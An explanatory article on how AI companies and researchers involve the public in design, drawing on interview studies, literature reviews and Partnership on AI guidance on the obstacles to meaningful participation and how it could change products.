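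Interviewees often did not know who in their company was responsible for participation. Projects started when a particular problem came up, and the people running them were too busy to find colleagues who had done something similar. The work also brought little recognition. One practitioner recalled getting good funding for a project and then being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants.

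Groves and colleagues conducted their interviews between September 2022 and January 2023, around the launch of ChatGPT. Anthropic and OpenAI have since each consulted about a thousand people on chatbots' behaviour, so large laboratories now do more to involve the public than the interviews suggest. But the people they consulted had no authority to make decisions, and Groves and colleagues found the same in the projects their interviewees described.

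### Academic projects rarely hand over decisions

University researchers seldom give participants much authority, even though they don't have to satisfy customers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI. Most came from computing conferences, and some described work in companies and public bodies.

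| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, such as the factors it uses or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Researchers collected people's preferences or values in 68 of the projects, for example through surveys, interviews or role-play, but in 57 of those they did so only once. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects. Only three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

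The zero in the table partly reflects how the reviewers found the papers. They looked for descriptions of AI systems, and a team that participants had persuaded not to use AI would probably not have written one. Still, participants in the 80 projects could not have advised stopping, as Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to do.

*The Right to AI* (2025) similarly places AI practice in general no higher on Arnstein's ladder than informing or consulting people. Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, most of them public, civic or humanitarian. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, and less often in developing or training the model. The catalogue shows that people can take part before a system has a fixed purpose, but it can't show how often they do, because it includes only projects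 with documents showing that participants could influence decisions and excludes those that merely tested a product on users.

Healthcare has the same shortage. *Who Is in the Room?* cites a review, Long, Novak and Walsh's *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (2025), that kept only nine of 819 articles. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of healthcare projects that consider people's values, because a broad search also finds irrelevant articles and many projects never lead to an article.

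*Who Is in the Room?* gives an example of what developers may overlook when they don't involve the people affected. A hospital records the resuscitation of a three-year-old. Staff can use the video to document the treatment, discuss what went wrong, train colleagues or train an AI model. Parents might welcome the documentation but object to the AI training, and at 18 the child might be upset to learn that a company had used the footage. The paper suggests that the hospital contact the family within 48 hours and let them allow or refuse each use separately, with the strictest settings as the default. Engineers who knew only that privacy mattered could have settled for a single consent form.

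According to a systematic review the paper cites, AI tools that support doctors' decisions often fit badly into clinical work, partly because designers did not consult clinicians repeatedly during development.

### The companies' reasons

Cost is the most obvious obstacle, although paying participants may be a small part of it. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) gave each of their 17 workshop participants a £25 voucher for two and a half hours, or £425 in total. Staff time costs far more, particularly if a company wants to work with people who have no reason to trust it. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that you have to "invest before you need something from people". Many of the practitioners they interviewed also thought that companies lacked staff with the skills to work with community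 groups.

Time pressure is a related problem. Teams have launch dates and performance targets to meet, and a relationship that takes a year to build may not help them do so. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that participation often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. That is a fair defence if the two hours come early enough to change something, but if they come just before launch, the company may learn little and still be able to advertise that it consulted people.

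Some teams save time by using substitutes for participants. Delgado and colleagues spoke to a researcher whose participants had trained models to decide for them, because nobody could vote on a hundred decisions a day. Other teams use chatbots to play users. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society organisations, lists these synthetic participants among the tools spreading in public engagement, but prioritises direct contact with people. Unlike a model that a participant has trained and checked, a chatbot playing a rejected tenant does not reflect any particular tenant's choices.

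Secrecy limits what a company can ask participants. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) warns that legal and policy staff may be unable to share some information with participants, including statements that could suggest the company is liable for harm. Academics and charities may want to publish some of the work, which can conflict with intellectual property rules. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that even describing a company's methods could reveal something valuable. A confidentiality agreement would let participants see more of a product, but it could prevent them from warning others about it.

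Companies may also not know whom to ask. A national charity is easy to find, but it can be hard to tell whether it speaks for the people it claims to represent. A neighbourhood group may have no leader to contact. Checking whether an individual belongs to a marginalised group could invade that person's privacy or break the law. Employees with relevant experience are much easier to reach, but they may have little in common with poorer members of the same group, and may withhold criticism for fear of losing their jobs.

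Companies can more easily decide whom to involve when a product has a narrow purpose. A company building an app for COPD can start with patients, their families and the people who treat them. Interviewees in *Going public* found the choice much harder for general-purpose models, which may affect almost anyone. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company saw little use in it.

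Some practitioners hesitate to involve the people affected for ethical reasons. They worry about taking people's time and knowledge for a project that will not benefit them, or about participation-washing. One described how a company could talk to a few Black people, hear no objection and declare its product fair. These worries are a good reason to avoid a consultation that cannot change anything, but a weaker reason not to consult people at all, because the product will affect them either way.

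### What would help a workshop change a product

*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a designer, whom it calls Francine, who learned that a client of her software company was involved in harming migrant families. The client wanted help with its software, and Francine and a colleague drafted a letter explaining why they objected. Their immediate manager supported them, but a senior executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs, and that letting them refuse would "open a can of worms". The company hired a contractor to help the client instead.

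Francine recognised a problem of values and said so, as most ethics tools for designers teach people to do. Wong argues that such tools assume designers have the power to act on what they find. He wants researchers to work on the organisation as well, including its privacy and security reviews, user research and risk assessments. A company could, for example, release a project's budget only after managers had answered participants' objections in writing. A similar rule for employees would have required management to respond to the harm Francine described, though it might not have changed the decision.

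Tools can still help people who have some influence. Sadek and colleagues studied responsible-AI toolkits, sets of cards, worksheets or software that guide developers through ethical questions. In four online workshops, 17 early-career researchers, most of them master's students, matched the values in value sensitive design to cards from a Nokia toolkit and compared that toolkit with one from MIT. The two approaches had similar values. Examples and open-ended questions helped participants understand them and work together. Sadek and colleagues used these findings to write six guidelines for designing toolkits.

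The workshops did not test whether a toolkit changes a product, and they involved only people who could build AI. Many toolkits urge developers to include stakeholders but offer little advice on finding them. A good toolkit may also never reach a product team. After excluding toolkits focused on regulation, Sadek and colleagues were left with 21 for technical staff, of which only six showed signs of recent use. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, just 7% of respondents used any tool to help them involve stakeholders.

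Partnership on AI's guidance fills some of this gap with practical advice, developed over two years with a group of outside experts. It asks companies to do the following:

- **Before recruiting anyone,** establish what participants will be able to change and whether the company's leaders agree, then tell participants. The team should also read what is already known, so that people do not have to keep retelling painful experiences.
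- **Make it possible to take part.** This can mean paying participants and helping them with the paperwork, choosing a venue that wheelchair users can enter, hiring a sign language interpreter, translating materials or moving a deadline.
- **Report back.** Participants should hear what the team learned, how it will use this, and which suggestions it will not follow.
- **Have a plan for serious objections.** If participants show that a product would clearly harm people even when it works as intended, the company should have a process for reconsidering the project or withdrawing from it.

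Payment and accessibility affect who can attend. *Making AI Inclusive* (Park, 2022) treats all participation as labour that companies should recognise. Unpaid workshops will tend to miss people who would lose a day's wages by attending. Paying participants well and providing interpreters does not ensure that a company will act on the results.

The first and last items on the list are therefore the most likely to affect the product, but they need the support of people who seldom attend workshops. Partnership on AI points out that researchers and designers usually run a consultation, while executives, directors and investors control the budget and priorities. The company can also end a consultation at any time and keeps control of what it has learned. Before the first meeting, a team could ask an executive to sign a short statement of which decisions are still open, who will make them, and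 when participants will hear the outcome. If no executive will sign, the workshop would probably change little.

The guidance is voluntary, and there seems to be no study yet of whether companies that follow it change their products more than others do. Kallina and colleagues think legal pressure would be more effective, because practitioners already give weight to compliance. They propose a compulsory assessment at the start of a project, in which a company reports how it agreed on the system's purpose with the people affected. This would go further than the European rules on impact assessments, which mostly leave such consultation optional. Two people interviewed for *Going public* suggested learning from how the United States approves medical devices, a process in which they said companies have to involve patients. Another interviewee expected a "cat and mouse game", with companies looking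 for ways around any new rule.
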